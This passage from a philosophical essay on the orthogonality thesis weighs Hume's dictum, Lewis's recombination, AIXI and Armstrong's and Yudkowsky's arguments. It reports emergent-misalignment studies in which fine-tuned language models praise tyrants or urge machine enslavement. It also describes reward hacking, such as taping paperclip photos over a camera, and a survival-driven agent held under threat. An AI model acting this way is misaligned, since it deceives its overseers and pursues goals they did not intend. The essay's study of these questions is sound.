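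The admission does not damage his position if he is claiming only that any goal can be paired with any level of intelligence. An agent that wanted only paperclips on Monday and gave them up on Tuesday would still have combined that goal with that intelligence on Monday. An agent can also have the ability to reflect on its goals without having used it. Müller and Cannon may be right that general intelligence includes this ability, and that agents who use it tend to abandon trivial goals. But a brilliant paperclip maximiser would be impossible only if merely having that intelligence ruled out having the goal, even for a moment.

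### Judging a goal worthless and ceasing to want it

Häggström thinks his defence would fail if three contested claims about morality were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who learns them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not claim to have refuted it.

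In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung considers whether intelligence and morality might be entangled in some weaker way. The philosopher Peter Railton has argued, partly from the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. If so, it would be hard to remove an agent's moral sensitivity without also damaging its general intelligence. In a short account of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, and that most of the outstanding ones left Germany and Austria and spoke out.

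Evidence like this may show that intelligence and decency tend to go together in people, who mostly learn both from the same parents and teachers as they grow up. Dung notes that Railton's argument, taken strictly, is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since it allows that a superintelligence without moral goals is possible, though unlikely. He adds that the thesis does not claim that intelligence is independent of moral *reasoning*. A superintelligence might write the best papers in ethics and answer every question about what it ought to do without caring about doing it. A football player who wants her team to win has reason not to start caring about the other team instead, because she might then join it. Similarly, a machine that cares only about paperclips usually has no reason to exchange that goal for a better one, however well it understands why the other goal is better.

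Dung suggests that a critic would instead have to show that an agent could not have, or could not acquire, certain problem-solving abilities without particular final goals. Current training methods give him some reason to doubt this. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to get as much reward as it can, and researchers can train it with almost any reward function that does not give reward too rarely. Some systems have become very good at collecting points in video games by moving in circles forever, which their designers did not intend. Dung treats the reward function as fixing the system's final goal. But the function is usually a signal from outside the system, so our ability to vary it separately from the system's skill does not show that the goal and the skill are separate inside the system. Dung leaves open whether a system could acquire all of a superintelligence's abilities from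 just any reward function.

The remaining question is whether an agent that judges its goal worthless could still pursue it. Müller and Cannon consider a machine that has moral insight but lacks moral motivation, and ask whether this is possible at all. Strong moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 41% of the specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. If both views are true and moral truths are knowable, it may seem that a superintelligence would have to be moral.

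Dung replies that internalism, like the suggestion that a judgement counts as moral only if motivation accompanies it, settles only what to call a sincere moral judgement. Internalists usually agree that someone could understand moral theory very well and give excellent advice without being motivated to act on it. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist could conclude that it had not judged sincerely, but this would not have prevented the killing.

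Many internalists hold that the motivation that comes with a moral judgement can be outweighed. On this view, a maximiser that sincerely judged its work worthless might have a faint desire to stop and a much stronger desire to continue. Bostrom points out that a sufficiently strong standing desire would be enough for his thesis. The maximiser's final goals would then be slightly mixed, so, strictly, its intelligence could not be combined with a desire for *nothing but* paperclips, though one could get as close to that as one liked by making the other desire weaker.

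So the critic needs a stronger premise, that judging an end worthless removes the desire for it or always outweighs that desire. If Hume's dictum is true, no such connection can hold between wholly distinct states, so the judgement and the loss of the desire would have to overlap, as they would if there were besires. The critic must also show that nobody could reach the highest levels of intelligence without sincerely making the judgement. Müller and Cannon do this by counting the evaluation of ends as part of general intelligence, but they accept that the thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, the kind Bostrom meant. An agent with only this kind might fall short of their standard yet predict and plan better than any agent that met it.

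## Whether the principle is justified, and what "distinct" means in it

A philosopher who thinks that great intelligence must bring decent goals can accept Hume's dictum but deny that intelligence and goals are wholly distinct. Or she can reject the dictum, and with it step 1 of the argument from recombination, the premise that wholly distinct things combine freely. Lewis offered little support for the dictum beyond examples like the dragon and the unicorn.

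In 2010 Jessica Wilson (not the Alastair Wilson who writes about plenitude) asked what the dictum amounts to and why anyone should believe it. Lenart (2020), in *On the Lewisian Principle of Recombination and Quidditism*, adopts her formulation, that no necessary connections hold between things that are wholly distinct and intrinsically characterised. To characterise a thing intrinsically is to describe it as it is in itself. Barz (2021), in *The distinct existences argument revisited*, uses sunburn to explain why the second condition matters, much as Lewis uses the mayor. Nothing counts as sunburn unless sunshine caused it, but the skin on your neck could be in the same condition without any sunshine.

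Barz uses this point to defend Armstrong's argument about self-knowledge. Frank Jackson had objected that a husband is distinct from his wife, yet nobody can be a husband without having a wife. Barz replies that "the Queen's husband could not exist without the Queen" has two readings. On the first, no possible situation contains a man married to Queen Elizabeth but no Queen Elizabeth, which is true and consistent with the dictum. On the second, Prince Philip, the man who was in fact her husband, could not have existed if she had never been born. That would be a counterexample to the dictum, but it is false.

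Barz recognises that this defence may seem to give Armstrong less than he needs. "Experience" and "belief" may be descriptions like "husband", and Armstrong wanted to show that one could occur without the other *under those descriptions*. Free pairing, the claim that one agent can combine any goal with any level of capacity, must likewise hold under the descriptions of the goal and the capacity, because a physical state moved into a brilliant mind might no longer be a desire for paperclips.

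### Defences that need no argument

Hume argued that whatever we can conceive separately can exist separately. His modern followers mostly cannot rely on this argument, because we also seem able to conceive of water that is not H₂O, and many philosophers think that water could not have been anything else. Guigon's *Structural Parsimony* lists Jessica Wilson among several philosophers who have argued that Humeans endorse Hume's dictum without good grounds. Wilson considers whether the dictum might need no argument, either because it is true by meaning, like "bachelors are unmarried", or because it is a basic intuition that we have no good reason to question. She finds a good initial case for each proposal but concludes that both fail, although she suggests that argument might still support the dictum indirectly.

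Lewis's own views pose a difficulty for the claim that the dictum is true by meaning. In set theory, every object has a singleton, a set with that object as its only member. Guigon explains that Lewis took things to be wholly distinct if they do not overlap, and took a singleton to have no smaller parts. Socrates and his singleton are therefore wholly distinct. But Lewis also held that set theory is necessarily true, so if Socrates exists, his singleton must exist too. If the dictum were true by meaning, Lewis would have been contradicting himself as plainly as someone who speaks of a married bachelor. He seems instead to have accepted an exception because he thought mathematics needs sets.

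*Hume's Principle for Humeans* (2012) makes the related point that Hume's empiricism may have left no room for sets, whereas the philosophers who now call themselves Humeans believe in them. Barz avoids the problem by requiring wholly distinct things to share no parts, constituents or members, so that a set is not wholly distinct from its members. This repair is reasonable, but if we added to the list whenever someone found a new counterexample, the dictum would be safe only because we had decided to count every necessarily connected pair as not distinct.

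The appeal to intuition is strongest for objects that occupy separate places and weaker for properties of a single thing. Alastair Wilson quotes a passage in which Lewis asks whether one particle could be both positively and negatively charged, or whether the two properties exclude each other only under the actual laws of nature. Lewis says he does not see how we could decide. A goal and a level of intelligence in the same agent seem closer to two charges in the same particle than to a dragon beside a unicorn, so even Lewis's intuitions may not extend to them. Other philosophers have contrary intuitions. Some, for example, think that properties have their causal powers essentially, so that nothing could be negatively charged without repelling other negative charges.

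### Four tests of distinctness

Lewis remarked, in a passage that Lenart quotes, that the force of the denial of necessary connections "depends on what we take the distinct elements to be." It also depends on which test of distinctness we use. There are at least four possible tests, and they give different results on whether a final goal and a reasoning capacity are distinct.

| Two things are wholly distinct if… | Verdict on a goal and a capacity | What the dictum becomes |
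|---|---|---|
| they share no part | Distinct in some designs, if we count only the central states; not distinct if we count everything those states need in order to work | A substantive claim, with sets as an apparent exception |
| we can conceive of each without the other | Distinct for superb planning and a desire for paperclips; not distinct for that desire and the bare ability to represent things | The claim that whatever we can separate in thought can exist separately |
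| we can describe each intrinsically without mentioning the other | Distinct if we describe the physical states; probably not if we describe them as a goal and a capacity | A plausible claim about physical states, which may change their roles |
| each can exist without the other | Unknown until we know which goals and capacities can come apart | A triviality |

The test of shared parts is closest to Lewis's usage, but it is awkward to apply to a goal, which looks more like a state than an object. Barz suggests that we could treat mental states as "abstract particulars", so that the question is about this agent's wanting and not about wanting in general. But it is unclear what the parts of a wanting are. If the concept of a paperclip is a constituent of the desire for paperclips, then the desire shares a constituent with every belief about paperclips, and on Barz's broad test no agent's desire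 for paperclips is wholly distinct from its beliefs about them. That would make it too easy to defeat the Humean about motivation. Two sentences can share a word and still be true or false independently, so sharing a constituent does not show that two mental states are necessarily connected.

The second test has the best claim to be Hume's. *Hume on Possibility and Necessity* (1996) lists among his basic principles that two things are distinct just in case they are separable in thought. Most of us can imagine the brilliant paperclip maximiser, so this test makes it easy to show that her desire and her brilliance are distinct. But it also seems to count water and H₂O as distinct, since we can apparently think of one without the other, in which case the dictum is false. A defender can reply that someone who imagines water without H₂O is really imagining a different liquid that looks like water.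 But that brings back the earlier worry that we may have only partly imagined the paperclip maximiser.

On the third test, the description must leave out both the other thing and any relation to it. Lenart's work on physical properties shows how demanding this is. If recombination covers fundamental properties, then mass and charge, for example, could swap roles. Lenart argues that this makes sense only if something other than its role makes each property the property it is. The same reasoning applies to goals. If, as Lewis held, a state is a desire for paperclips because of its role, then a description that leaves out any relation to planning describes the state that plays the role and not the goal.

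The last test makes the argument from recombination circular. If "wholly distinct" means "able to exist apart", then the dictum is that things able to exist apart can exist apart, which is true by meaning. But step 2, the premise that final goals and reasoning capacities are wholly distinct, then means that they can exist apart. To know this, we would already have to know that no goal needs a particular level of capacity and that no level of capacity needs a particular goal, which is much of what the argument was supposed to establish.

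Even if goals and capacities passed the test, it would not follow that any goal can be paired with any capacity, because two things may each be able to exist without the other but never together. A tile can be round without being square, and square without being round, but it cannot be both. Barz's formal version of the dictum covers only existing apart. Someone who thinks that no great intelligence could care only about paperclips is claiming that the two exclude each other. To reply, we would need the other half of Lewis's principle, that anything can coexist with anything else.

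These verdicts make it hard to defend both steps of the argument at once. If the test for distinctness is easy to pass, as separate conceivability is, step 2 looks safe but step 1 becomes doubtful. A stricter test protects step 1, but makes it harder to show that goals and capacities pass. To show that they pass the last test, we would first have to prove the argument's conclusion.

### Cameron's circle

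Lewis's principle relies on the notion of a duplicate, which shares all of a thing's intrinsic properties. Cameron argues that this makes the principle impossible to justify, even if we settle what "distinct" means. Lewis defines his terms in a circle, but circular definitions alone are not the problem. Quine complained that philosophers explain analytic truth through synonymy, synonymy through necessity, and necessity through analytic truth, but anyone who speaks a language can already recognise many synonyms, so we have a starting point that doesn't depend on those definitions. Cameron thinks we have no such starting point for Lewis's circle, because we lack a reason to believe the principle, not an understanding of it.

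Call a thing lonely if nothing exists except it and its parts, and accompanied otherwise. Rae Langton and Lewis proposed that a basic intrinsic property must be independent of accompaniment, which means that all four of these are possible:

- a lonely thing has the property;
- a lonely thing lacks it;
- an accompanied thing has it;
- an accompanied thing lacks it.

Being square meets these conditions. Being married does not, since no lonely thing is married. (Langton and Lewis add further conditions to exclude properties that someone has put together artificially, with "or".)

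Recombination implies that everything has a possible lonely duplicate. If some object were *intrinsically* such that it was related to something else, none of its duplicates could be lonely, and the principle would be false. We therefore need an analysis of intrinsic properties that excludes such cases, as Langton and Lewis's would. But to check their analysis, we need to know what lonely things could be like, and so whether there could be any. Lewis says recombination is our best guide to such questions. We cannot use it here, because we are still trying to find out whether it is true.

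Free pairing doesn't require anything to exist alone, but a similar problem affects the half of the principle that it does require. Suppose a craving for paperclips had an intrinsic property that guaranteed its owner reasoned badly. Then no duplicate of the craving could exist in a good reasoner. We can't use the principle to show that there are no such properties, because it is true only if there are none.

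One way out that Cameron considers is that we can tell without any theory that some properties, such as being square, are intrinsic. Cameron agrees that we can, but replies that this ordinary understanding doesn't settle whether every intrinsic property could belong to a lonely thing. A Humean might say instead that the denial of necessary connections is too basic to need a justification. Cameron answers that we would still need a reason to think that a principle about duplicates, a technical notion, expresses the denial correctly.

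I think the best reply is that neither claim has to be justified before the other. Two crossword answers may each be little more than a guess, but if they fit each other, the clues and the rest of the grid, we have good reason to accept both. In Lewis's case, the clues are our existing beliefs about what is possible, most of which nobody derived from a theory. Cameron objects that those beliefs do not cover lonely duplicates, so we cannot use them to tell whether the principle generates impossible worlds. But scientists accept laws that cover cases nobody has observed, as long as the laws fit the observed cases and are simpler than their rivals.

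### Recombination as a law about possible worlds

Lewis defended his whole theory of possibility by arguing that we should seek a theory that is "systematic and devoid of arbitrariness" and believe in the worlds that the best such theory contains. Alastair Wilson argues that plenitude, the demand for enough possible worlds, also amounts to no more than this. On Lewis's account, a law of nature is a generalisation that belongs to the best summary of everything that happens in a world, meaning the one that best combines simplicity with informativeness. Wilson applies the same standard to all the worlds together and calls the resulting generalisations "laws of the plurality".

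Recombination does well by this standard, since it is short and implies a great deal. It also removes a kind of arbitrariness. If there is a world with a dragon to the left of a unicorn, nothing about that arrangement could explain why there is no world with the dragon on the right. Wilson thinks recombination needs two additional principles. The first is that there are infinitely many fundamental properties, including infinitely many that our world lacks. The second would fill in missing values of a magnitude. Lewis suggested this in a 1983 letter, where he wrote that recombination needed supplementing by "some sort of principle of Inter/Extrapolation". If intelligence is a magnitude, a principle like this could supply levels of it that no actual mind has reached.

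Philosophers who don't believe in Lewis's concrete worlds can use the same defence, which doesn't require anyone to accept everything that seems possible at first glance. Lewis himself refused to, telling van Inwagen that he was not so gullible as to think us all wholly right about how a world could be.

However, this kind of support is weaker for some applications of the principle than for others. We can rearrange dragons and unicorns freely because we see no reason why one arrangement should be possible and another not. Someone who thinks a great intelligence would have to care about more than paperclips believes there is such a reason, perhaps that evaluating ends is part of intelligence, so the gap she proposes in what is possible isn't arbitrary. To find out whether the gap exists, we have to assess her reason, and we can't do that by appealing to the simplicity of recombination elsewhere.

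### What a doubter can still accept

Guigon proposes a rule for people who are unsure about the dictum: "do not necessarily connect distinct entities beyond necessity." He calls it the Humean Solvent and compares it with Ockham's razor, the advice not to believe in more things than we need. Even someone who thinks causes necessitate their effects can follow the rule, if she finds she cannot explain causation any other way. Guigon argues that Lewis followed it, and that this explains why he accepted the connection between Socrates and his singleton while resisting others.

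Guigon defends the rule by pointing out that necessary connections reduce the number of possibilities. A grid of sixteen pixels, each on or off, allows 65,536 patterns. If two pixels at opposite corners had to differ, only 32,768 would remain. Anyone who believes in this restriction should be able to explain why the other patterns are impossible, although each seems coherent. Guigon appeals to Stephen Yablo's view that conceiving is like seeing. We sometimes see things wrongly, but it is reasonable to trust our eyes until we have grounds to doubt them. The case of water and H₂O would then show only that conceiving is fallible.

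On this view, someone who doubts the dictum can still presume that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, and ask those who disagree for a reason. Opponents can give one without asserting a necessary connection between distinct things. Guigon recommends looking first for an account on which the things are not distinct, or on which the connection lies only in how we represent them. Opponents might therefore say that intelligence includes the evaluation of ends, or that we would not call the maximiser "fully rational", though the second answer leaves the maximiser possible.

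This presumption is much weaker than the dictum. A good enough argument can defeat it, and it gives little help against people to whom the maximiser seems impossible. Guigon acknowledges that respect for how things seem also counts against recognising too many possibilities. Someone who finds a basic craving for paperclips unintelligible can therefore claim some support from how things seem.

Most reasons for doubting the dictum have nothing to do with minds in particular. For example, even if Socrates could not exist without the set whose only member is Socrates, that is no reason to think that a genius could not be obsessed with paperclips. The view that properties have their causal powers essentially matters more, because it makes the laws governing those properties necessary and so rules out many of the worlds that Lewis accepted. On that view, a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible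 only if some kind of matter could form one while behaving as that kind of matter must, but the view itself does not imply that none could.

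## Showing free pairing by describing the agent

A defender of free pairing can argue for it without recombination. One can show that a bicycle with square wheels could give a smooth ride by drawing a road of suitably curved bumps and working out how the wheels would roll over it, without a general principle about which shapes go together. Similarly, if someone can coherently describe an agent that reasons superbly and wants only paperclips, then such an agent is possible, whether or not distinct existences can be freely recombined. Most writers who defend the orthogonality thesis argue this way, and nearly all their descriptions treat the goal as a component that one could take out and replace.

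### Three ways around the Humean theory

Bostrom gives three ways in which any goal might be combined with any level of intelligence even if the Humean theory of motivation is false. The theory would be false if some beliefs, perhaps beliefs about what is good, could move an agent without a desire.

Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override them. Or it could be as intelligent as you like and never acquire such beliefs. It might predict every sentence of a debate about ethics without coming to hold any of the views it predicts. Bostrom similarly argues that, even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully comprehended them, an agent might lack whatever faculty full comprehension requires and still be faultless at finding means to ends.

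His third suggestion is that someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire. The Humean theory would then not apply to it. But if a state is a desire because of the role it plays, a system with no such states has final goals only in a thinner sense, perhaps that it reliably steers the world towards one outcome.

Bostrom states all three as conditionals. The third, for example, works only if someone could build the alien system to pursue any given goal, and he doesn't describe such a system.

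### AIXI

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong (not David Armstrong, who wrote about self-knowledge) argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, apart from a few awkward kinds. He describes some such agents, beginning with AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined.

AIXI receives observations and rewards, and chooses the actions that maximise its expected total reward, averaged over every environment that a computer program could generate. At each step it considers all the programs *q* that would have produced exactly what it has experienced so far, and takes the action *a* with the highest value of

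Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) · R(*q*, *a*).

Here ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits. R(*q*, *a*) is the total reward AIXI would receive, up to some fixed time, if *q* were the true environment and it took action *a* and then kept choosing by the same rule. Shorter programs get more weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations of its experience.

Suppose AIXI has two buttons, and only two programs fit its past. In the first program, which is 10 bits long, the left button makes a paperclip and the right button does nothing. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the buttons are swapped. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so AIXI in effect gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If it gets a reward of 1 for a paperclip, it presses the left button. If it gets a reward of 1 for there being no paperclip, it presses the right one. Only R differs between the two cases, since the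 weights depend only on the programs and the evidence.

According to Armstrong, AIXI is the theoretically best agent of its kind whatever reward we give it, and we can define a reward for any goal whose achievement we can measure. If he is right, every such goal can be paired with the highest level of intelligence on Bostrom's graph.

But strictly speaking, AIXI maximizes its reward, not the number of paperclips. If a camera counts paperclips and sends the reward, AIXI can get the same reward from a photograph of paperclips taped over the lens. Armstrong sets such measurement problems aside. We could try to avoid them by replacing R with a function that counts the paperclips inside each program, but the programs include every possible physics, and we would have to define a paperclip in each one. AIXI therefore illustrates free pairing best for goals about what the agent will observe. It is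 also incomputable. A computable version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs up to a length *l* and a running time *t*, and its computation time per step grows in proportion to *t* · 2^*l*. If *l* is 300 bits, 2^*l* is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Bennett on the machine that interprets AIXI

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or equivalently on the machine that runs it. On another machine, the first of the two programs might take 12 bits and the second 10. An AIXI that measured length by that machine would swap their probabilities and press the other button after the same experience.

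The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett built an objection on this in 2025. Software does nothing until a machine interprets it, so AIXI's performance depends on the interpreter, and we cannot call AIXI the best possible agent without qualification. He also argues that an agent's embodiment favours some goals over others.

In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that a badly chosen interpreter can make AIXI stick to almost any behaviour. Such an interpreter gives enormous weight to environments in which the slightest departure from that behaviour ends all future reward. As long as the behaviour brings in a little reward, AIXI never departs from it, and so never learns that the danger isn't real.

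Bennett's objection undermines Armstrong's claim that AIXI is the best agent for every goal, but free pairing requires only that each goal have *some* highly capable agent, and we may choose a different machine and body each time. Webbed feet are better for swimming than for climbing, which shows that no one kind of foot is neutral between the two, but other feet may still climb well. To refute free pairing, Bennett would need a goal that every possible body and every possible interpreter serve badly. His objection seems to refute only neutrality, the idea that a single design would serve all goals equally well.

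The objection does raise a difficulty about the phrase "level of intelligence". If we can rate agents only relative to a body and a set of tasks, there may be no fact about whether a paperclip maximiser and a philanthropist with very different bodies are *equally* intelligent. Free pairing would then be vague in some cases but still definite in extreme ones, because we can tell that two agents both predict and plan far better than any human even if we can't rank them against each other.

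### An impossible designer and its possible products

To get from AIXI to agents that could exist in our universe, Armstrong imagines that something like AIXI, with unlimited resources, has the goal G and sets out to build an AI that obeys our physics and will achieve G. Because it is so intelligent, it will build the most effective agent for G that our physics allows. That agent could exist because it obeys our physics, even though its designer could not.

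Armstrong then argues that anyone who denies this must believe there is some goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. A human society that badly wanted to build an algorithm with that goal, and had a million years and huge resources, would have to fail. Neither reinforcement learning nor evolutionary pressure could produce one. The society could not even achieve G by its own efforts, since Armstrong counts the society itself as an algorithm. He thinks this last claim conflicts with everything we know about human nature.

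The list is effective against anyone who thinks that intelligence cannot *serve* certain ends, but less effective against someone who thinks that intelligence excludes certain *final* goals. She can agree that the super-agent would build the best possible device for making paperclips, and add that the device would be either not very intelligent or a brilliant agent with some other final goal, which makes paperclips because the super-agent has arranged to pay it. A society that made paperclips because a powerful being had threatened to destroy it would also be pursuing paperclips only as a means. Armstrong's informal working definition doesn't distinguish final goals from means. It says that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and by that test the paid agent has the goal of making paperclips.

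Armstrong has a reply of sorts, which is to turn means into ends by building a threat into the agent. A person with a gun to her head may use all her ingenuity to do what the gunman wants, and she is no less intelligent for being threatened. A single program could contain both roles. One part only has to check whether paperclips are accumulating, and punish or erase the other part if they are not. The other part is highly intelligent and cares above all about its own survival, so the whole program pursues paperclips with all that part's ingenuity. Armstrong suggests that if the intelligent part were at all like a human, it would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors.

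Whether paperclips are a *final* goal of the whole program is open to dispute. A company can exist to make paperclips even if everyone in it works for the wages, and we don't usually think the company has a mind that wants them. The critic can say that the program contains only one serious reasoner, whose final goal is to survive. But a genius that cares above all about its own survival is also a counterexample to the view that great intelligence brings decent goals with it.

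Armstrong's argument from oracles does not rely on threats. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a given action. If we could build one, we could connect it to an AI with human-level ability and the goal G. The second AI would ask the oracle which action would best achieve G, and then take that action. Armstrong concludes that the combined system would be a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who denies that such a superintelligence is possible must also deny that oracles are possible. He finds it hard to believe that oracles are impossible, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions and choose among them. The denier has to say that this general skill disappears when the goal changes.

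The two programs could exchange millions of questions and answers a second inside a computer, with nothing to mark where one mind ended and the other began. The pair could therefore count as a single agent, even though a foolish king does not become wise by having a wise adviser.

### Asking a question of fact and acting on the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version doesn't need the second agent. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on Arbital, a website he helped to create, starts from Hume's distinction between statements about what is the case and statements about what ought to be. "Which action would lead to the most paperclips?" is a question about what is the case. We can answer it without considering whether paperclips are worth having, just as we can work out whether it is sunny without considering whether to go outside. If a system works out the answer and is built to then take that action,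 through whatever motors or messages it controls, it never judges what is worthwhile. Its indifference to what is worthwhile therefore need not stop it from finding the action or taking it.

Yudkowsky recognises a gap here. No real reasoner can think about everything, so it must choose which experiments to run and which questions to investigate with its limited computing time, and this choice seems to require a judgement about what matters. He answers with what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the claim that certain means, such as knowledge and resources, are useful for almost any end. The paperclip maximiser can rank experiments by how much they will eventually help it make paperclips, which will lead it to do a great deal of ordinary science. A curious physicist may enjoy the work more, but that gives her no advantage if the maximiser can tell as well as she can which research will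 be useful.

A sceptic may object that this kind of argument proves too much. The space of possible minds is enormous, so by the same reasoning it should contain a superb reasoner that believes that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital grants that the bare appeal to the size of the space is open to this objection, but replies that the analogy fails in the details. A mind that gets its sums wrong will mispredict things, like the reasoner who rejects evolution, but we can change an agent's preferences without changing its predictions about quarks. False beliefs and unusual goals also differ when an agent can modify itself. An agent that believes the sky is green has reason to look up and correct the belief, whereas a paperclip maximiser, as Häggström also argued, will usually make more paperclips by keeping its goal.

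I think this argument can challenge the critic even if she rejects the composite agent. If the part that answers questions can, on its own, work out superbly which actions lead to the most paperclips, and it has no goals of its own, then great reasoning ability can exist without decent goals, or without any goals. If she replies that nothing could answer such questions so well without decent goals, she has to explain why finding out facts about wire requires them.

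Her best answer may be about efficiency. For the simplest agents of this kind, the entry relies on formulas for agents that are larger than their environments and can be given any goal. It also mentions research on agents that can reason about their own successors and keep their preferences stable. As of early 2017, these agents needed computation time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. Yudkowsky replies that a critic must claim that we can make such procedures efficient for protecting sentient life but not for making paperclips.

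That is a fair demand, but it does not cover every way efficiency might depend on the goal. According to the entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave some weight to the possibility that only certain goals, perhaps only goals about the agent's own sensory data, would be stable in powerful agents of realistic size. Human-friendly goals might not be among them, in which case the failure of free pairing would be bad news. One reader asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" includes a crude search with unlimited computing power. If it does, the thesis is much easier to defend than if it requires an agent that makes good use of limited resources.

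### Whether trained models have a replaceable goal

Armstrong points out that his conclusion would be trivially true for an AI whose designers write down a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome, and program it to choose whatever has the highest expected value. We could simply substitute another function. But he adds that a utility function may instead be just our summary of an agent's preferences, with no counterpart inside the agent. Neural networks, evolved programs and human beings are not built around a separate utility function, so he treats them as the harder case.

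*Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post about an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, gives a reason why such separation might be rare. A system that can apply its whole intelligence to any goal has to work out each plan from scratch. Storing solutions to recurring problems takes less computation, but the stored solutions suit the goals that made them useful. If we reverse the evaluation function of a chess program that has memorised thousands of good opening moves, its search will still be useful, but the memorised openings will be the wrong ones. The post therefore treats full orthogonality as one end of a trade-off between generality and efficiency, with real designs at various points along it.

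Researchers can study this experimentally with language models. These models learn most of what they can do by predicting huge amounts of text, and developers then adjust their behaviour with a much smaller amount of further training, called fine-tuning. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that praised tyrants or recommended that machines enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. When the requests in the training data said that the insecure code was for a class on computer security, the effect almost vanished. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

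Later that year Edward Turner and colleagues trained smaller models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous advice about sport. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and 99% of the answers were coherent. In one case they caused the misalignment with a single very small add-on to the model's weights. Anna Soligo and colleagues, including Turner, then found a direction in one misaligned model's internal activity that they could use to suppress misaligned answers in other fine-tuned versions of the same model, even those trained on different data.

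At first sight this looks like a goal component. The researchers made a small adjustment, and the model seemed to want different things while remaining articulate. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) makes a similar claim, that models produce different kinds of harmful answers through a single mechanism separate from their other mechanisms.

In the usual test, which that paper follows, a second language model scores each answer for alignment and coherence. A model could get much worse at mathematics or planning and still write coherent paragraphs, so these scores alone do not establish that intelligence stayed the same while the aims changed. It is also hard to tell what changed. The paper notes that a model trained on risky financial advice may well give a reckless answer to "How do I make a quick buck?" only because its training taught it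 to. The paper therefore counts an answer as emergent misalignment only if it falls outside the subject of the training data.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) objects that a single percentage cannot distinguish two models misaligned in different ways. Its benchmark compares eight models before and after fine-tuning on thirteen datasets, measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, and includes harmless training data as a control. If one dataset mainly produces deceit and another mainly produces hostility, "the model's goal" poorly describes what fine-tuning changes.

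Other findings suggest that these models' aims are hard to separate from their other traits. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning leads to broad misalignment, which is worse on some questions than on others. The researchers could partly predict which questions would go badly from the model's internal activity on them before fine-tuning. They also found a moderate to high overlap between the shifts that fine-tuning caused in the model's activity on the training questions and on the test questions. Varying the learning schedule did not produce a version that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. It might therefore be hard to insert one bad habit into such a model and leave its other dispositions alone.

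So trained models seem to contain something between a chess program's replaceable evaluation function and the tick's single state that both detects and drives behavior. Occasional nasty answers to questions are weak evidence of a final goal. Even if no present model had a replaceable goal, some other design might, so the experiments are much better evidence about what current methods are likely to produce than about free pairing.

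### Possible and likely to be built

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another forum post, criticizes people who argue that dangerous combinations of intelligence and goals are possible and then proceed as if they had shown that such combinations are likely. Some go further and treat intelligence and goals as statistically independent, so that learning how intelligent an agent is would tell us nothing about what it wants. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to imply no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny and the author admits that some people may have misread the question, but the two readings are easy to confuse.

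The post argues, rightly I think, that the papers by Bostrom and Armstrong support only the claim about possibility. Bostrom even asserts a relationship himself, that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to give to an AI than human ones. There could be others. Most developers want to build systems that do not harm people, and perhaps this will be about as easy as building any other kind. Perhaps no system can learn to predict social behaviour well without acquiring some sense of responsibility. Describing a paperclip maximiser, however carefully, could not rule out these suggestions.

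People who expect AI to be dangerous need a separate argument at this point, and some of them say so. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes the claim that a superintelligence could in principle pursue any ultimate goal from the claim that current methods could in practice produce an enormous and unpredictable variety of goals. *AGI Ruin*, from MIRI, the research institute where both men work, likewise lists orthogonality and the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals as separate sources of danger.

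*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist among all possible minds, but denies that we should expect realistic training, self-modification and competition to produce one. As such an agent becomes more intelligent, it must keep translating "paperclip" into its latest understanding of physics, resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and hold off rivals that pursue intelligence and power directly. All of this takes resources. Following the philosopher Nick Land, the essay concludes that competition will favour agents that value intelligence for its own sake, and that these agents need not be kind to us.

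The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser can pursue intelligence and power as means. The essay answers that this shows only that such an agent could behave like its rivals for a while, and that success in competition also depends on whether its motives survive reflection and changes in its concepts. How much any handicap matters depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose the maximiser's resources grow by 9% in each period and its rival's by 10%. If they start level, the rival will have about two and a half times as much after a hundred periods, and over nine thousand times as much after a thousand. A small handicap is therefore decisive in a long competition, but it may never matter if the maximiser gets a head start and eliminates its rivals early.

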